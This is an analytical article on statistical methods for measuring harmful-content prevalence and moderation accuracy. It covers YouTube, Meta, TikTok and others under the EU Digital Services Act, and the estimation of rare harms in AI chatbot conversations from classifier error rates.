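According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, the rate excludes spam and livestreams that haven't become on-demand videos. The published 95% interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes, which could matter more than sampling error. If reviewers wrongly marked 0.05% of harmless views as violating, the rate would rise by about 0.05 percentage points, but the interval for late 2020 was only 0.02 points wide.

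The sampling is also hard to reconstruct. Google describes "a sample of all videos that have been viewed" on its FAQ page, but a sample of views in its transparency report. Either can give a valid estimate, but the two need different weights. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains that YouTube used variants of importance sampling, which makes some videos more likely to be selected than others. A reader would need each video's chance of selection to repeat the calculation. Pinterest's engineers have at least published the formula they use for this chance.

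The rate can change when the rules change. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised the rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Relaxing a rule would lower the rate, even if people watched the same videos.

The prevalence rate also depends on what counts as a view. *YouTube to change how it counts video views* (Combs, 2026) reported that a new way of counting would take effect on August 24, 2026, and that many creators might see higher numbers. If 1,700 of a million views are violating, and a new definition adds 200,000 harmless views and no violating ones, the rate falls from 0.17% to 0.14%. In March 2025, YouTube changed how it counted views of its short videos, called Shorts, and Google stated that the methods behind its transparency report stayed the same. Readers need the same assurance each time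 the definition changes.

### Accuracy reports under European law

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to report on their content moderation at least once a year, or twice a year for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 15 requires the reports to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language.

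The law doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues point out that a company could choose whichever metric and test data make it look best. They argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall (another name for the TPR). Low precision means a platform removes a lot of permitted speech, and low recall means it leaves up a lot of harmful content.

Since then, a common template has required accuracy, precision and recall in a machine-readable format. The first reports to use it covered the second half of 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives the number of moderation decisions in areas such as scams as an example of what people can now compare. Those counts don't measure prevalence, since a platform may remove more scams because it has more of them or because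 it has got better at finding them.

In a report posted on February 27 (Social Media Today, 2026), TikTok put the precision of its automated moderation at 97.6%. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) includes this figure in a comparison of eight platforms. It means that about 976 of every 1,000 items the systems marked broke the rules. Precision would be the same whether the systems missed another 64 violations or another 10,000, but recall would be 94% in the first case and 9% in the second.

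TikTok also reported a recall of 93.8%, but that figure depends on which items the company tested.

### What the test sets contained

A reader can estimate the make-up of a test set from the three reported figures. For each violating item in the set, the classifier makes 1 − TPR misses and TPR × (1/precision − 1) false alarms on average. Dividing the overall error rate by the sum of these gives the violating share of the test set:

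$$\frac{1-\mathrm{accuracy}}{(1-\mathrm{TPR})+\mathrm{TPR}\,(1/\mathrm{precision}-1)}$$

TikTok's accuracy was 91.8%, so its error rate was 8.2%. The denominator is 0.062 + 0.023, or 0.085, so about 96% of the tested items broke the rules. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for other figures Trujillo and colleagues collected.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall (TPR) | Implied violating share of the test set |
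|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The calculation assumes that all three figures describe the same set of items. If a company averaged them over several languages or systems, the result is only approximate.

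TikTok's set can't be a random sample of its videos, because 96% of the items break the rules. It may consist mostly of videos that had already been flagged, and recall measured on those would leave out violations that nobody flagged. Facebook's set looks much more like an ordinary mix of posts, so its recall of 52% may be the more informative figure, although it makes Facebook look far worse than TikTok.

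Accuracy is nearly useless when violations are rare. YouTube's systems reportedly caught 0.15% of the violations in user content (their recall) and were still 98.92% accurate. A system that marked nothing would have had the same accuracy to two decimal places. Trujillo and colleagues found no explanation for the low recall.

Snapchat's reported precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from a single test set. Given that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least 89% even if every item were violating, but Snapchat reported 84%. It reported these metrics by country, so averaging across countries might explain the discrepancy.

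Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the EU's Transparency Database, to which platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision. The two should agree on how often a platform acted on its own initiative against violations of its terms. TikTok reported 259 million such actions and submitted 169 million records. For user content on YouTube, the figures were 30 million actions and 0.17 million records. All eight platforms had problems of some kind. The researchers recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication, and a simple arithmetic check would have caught the problem in Snapchat's figures.

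### Estimating recall from a sample

Measuring recall properly requires looking at content that the platform left up. If a platform removes R items with precision P, and a share p of the V items still visible break the rules, then

$$\mathrm{recall}=\frac{R\,P}{R\,P+V\,p}$$

A random sample of removals is enough to estimate P. Estimating p is harder because violations among visible posts are rare. Wei and colleagues propose using the stratified sampling described earlier.

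In a simulation with news comments, a keyword filter removed about 57,000 comments, of which 58%, or about 33,000, were toxic. About 67,000 other toxic comments remained visible, so the filter's recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, was 33%, even though it classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly. Estimating the toxic share of visible comments to within a fifth of its true value would give a recall estimate between 28.9% and 37.9%.

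They then tried the method on real comments from six Reddit forums in December 2022, looking for personal attacks. They labelled 400 visible comments per forum. They had no reliable copies of the removed comments, so they assumed that all of them were personal attacks, which makes their recall estimates upper limits.

| Forum | Share of visible comments that were personal attacks | Share of all comments removed | Highest possible recall |
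|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The r/politics estimate is informative despite the missing data because, apart from sampling error, moderators there removed at most about a tenth of the personal attacks. The r/legaladvice figure is much less useful because moderators there also remove many off-topic comments. If only one removal in ten was for a personal attack, recall would be about a third. The removals also included manual ones, whereas the law requires information only about automated systems.

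The number of labels needed rises quickly as violations become rarer. To estimate a prevalence of 1% to within a fifth of its value, a platform would need to label about 9,500 randomly sampled items. At 0.1%, it would need to label about 96,000. Even if stratified sampling halved those numbers, measuring very rare harms would still require many labels.

### Platforms' objections

In 2019, the expert panel that reviewed Facebook's metrics made 15 recommendations, and the first was to publish accuracy rates. Facebook replied that reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts, which makes a label's accuracy hard to judge. That is true, but the same disagreements affect prevalence, which Facebook was already publishing. A company could also report precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, as a range. If 850 of 1,000 removed posts clearly broke the rules, 50 clearly did not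 and reviewers disagreed about 100, precision was between 85% and 95%.

Davy, a former data scientist on Canva's trust and safety team, replies in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that companies already rely on such metrics internally. Davy criticizes Meta for not publishing its precision. Meta has published it since December 2025, but the broader argument still applies to recall. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that at least some of the extra removals were mistakes, but it doesn't show how many, because not everyone appeals.

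The panel also asked for prevalence by posts, not just by views. Facebook answered that its sample of views couldn't provide this. A few posts get most of the views, so an estimate of the number of violating posts would be very uncertain. The sample also leaves out posts that nobody saw and can miss posts that the company removed early. The panel agreed, and Facebook decided that a separate labelling effort was not a priority. This objection is stronger than the one about ambiguity because the company would have to pay for a new sample.

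Facebook gave a similar reason for not promising prevalence figures for subgroups, since it had designed its sample to measure the whole platform. In *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), Facebook added that a few of the recommendations weren't feasible given how it reviews content. Under legal pressure, Facebook and Instagram have since provided some of this detail. They now report the accuracy of their automated systems in all 24 official EU languages, though this is different from reporting prevalence in each.

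### Rare harms in AI conversations

AI developers have begun to publish similar rates. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A false positive rate that would be excellent for most purposes can be too high for measuring a rate this low.

Suppose 700 of a million users show such signs, and a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% identifies all 700. It also marks about 1,000 of the other users, so it marks about 0.17% of users in total. If no users showed any signs, the classifier would still mark about 0.1% of them, which is more than the true rate of 0.07% in the first case.

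Now suppose a developer reports a raw count of 0.07%, from a classifier with a TPR of 0.90. The true rate depends almost entirely on the FPR:

| FPR | Prevalence implied by a raw count of 0.07% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.078% |
| 0.03% | 0.044% |
| 0.06% | 0.011% |
| 0.07% | 0% |

To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 0.03%, the developer would have to test the classifier on about 10,000 harmless cases without a single false positive.

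False positives accumulate when a developer classifies messages but counts users. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, the false positive rate is 0.01% per message, and errors are independent, then someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 0.5% chance of being counted, about seven times the 0.07% estimate. The developer would therefore need to measure the false positive rate per user directly.

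A human check of a random sample of the marked users would help. In the first example, reviewers would find that about 41% of the marked users really showed signs, and 41% of 0.17% is 0.07%. If the reviewers are right, this figure is a minimum for the true rate, because it leaves out anyone the classifier missed. Estimating how many it missed requires a sample of unmarked users, and privacy rules may limit who can read their conversations.

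A developer may also report that a new model gives fewer harmful responses than the old one. The same judge can have different error rates on two models' responses, as Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed, so the reader needs the judge's TPR and FPR for each model.

### What a company should disclose

Five disclosures would let a reader check most of these figures:

1. **The population and the unit.** The company should state whether it counts posts, views, messages or users, what it leaves out, and when it changed a rule or the definition of a view.
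2. **The sampling probabilities.** These include the number of items labelled in each group, so that a reader can see how few low-scoring items reviewers examined.
3. **The date and source of the gold labels.** A TPR measured on content that was already flagged, or before writers adapted, may be much too high for the current population.
4. **The TPR and FPR, with intervals.** Human reviewers' error rates belong here too if their labels produce the estimate. The company should measure the rates for the same unit and kind of content as the estimate.
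5. **Any other use of the classifier.** The company should disclose whether the classifier, or a closely related one, also removes content, filters a model's responses or helps to train the model.

None of this requires publishing users' posts or revealing which items reviewers will read next.

In the running example, a platform might report that its classifier marked 2.43% of posts in September, and that the platform also uses this classifier to remove posts. It might also report a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02, measured on a random sample labelled in January. A reader could reproduce the adjusted count of 0.49% from these figures. The reader would also see that writers had had eight months to learn what the classifier catches, and could ask for new gold labels. If the TPR had fallen to 0.45 on the new labels, the same raw count would give a prevalence of 1%.
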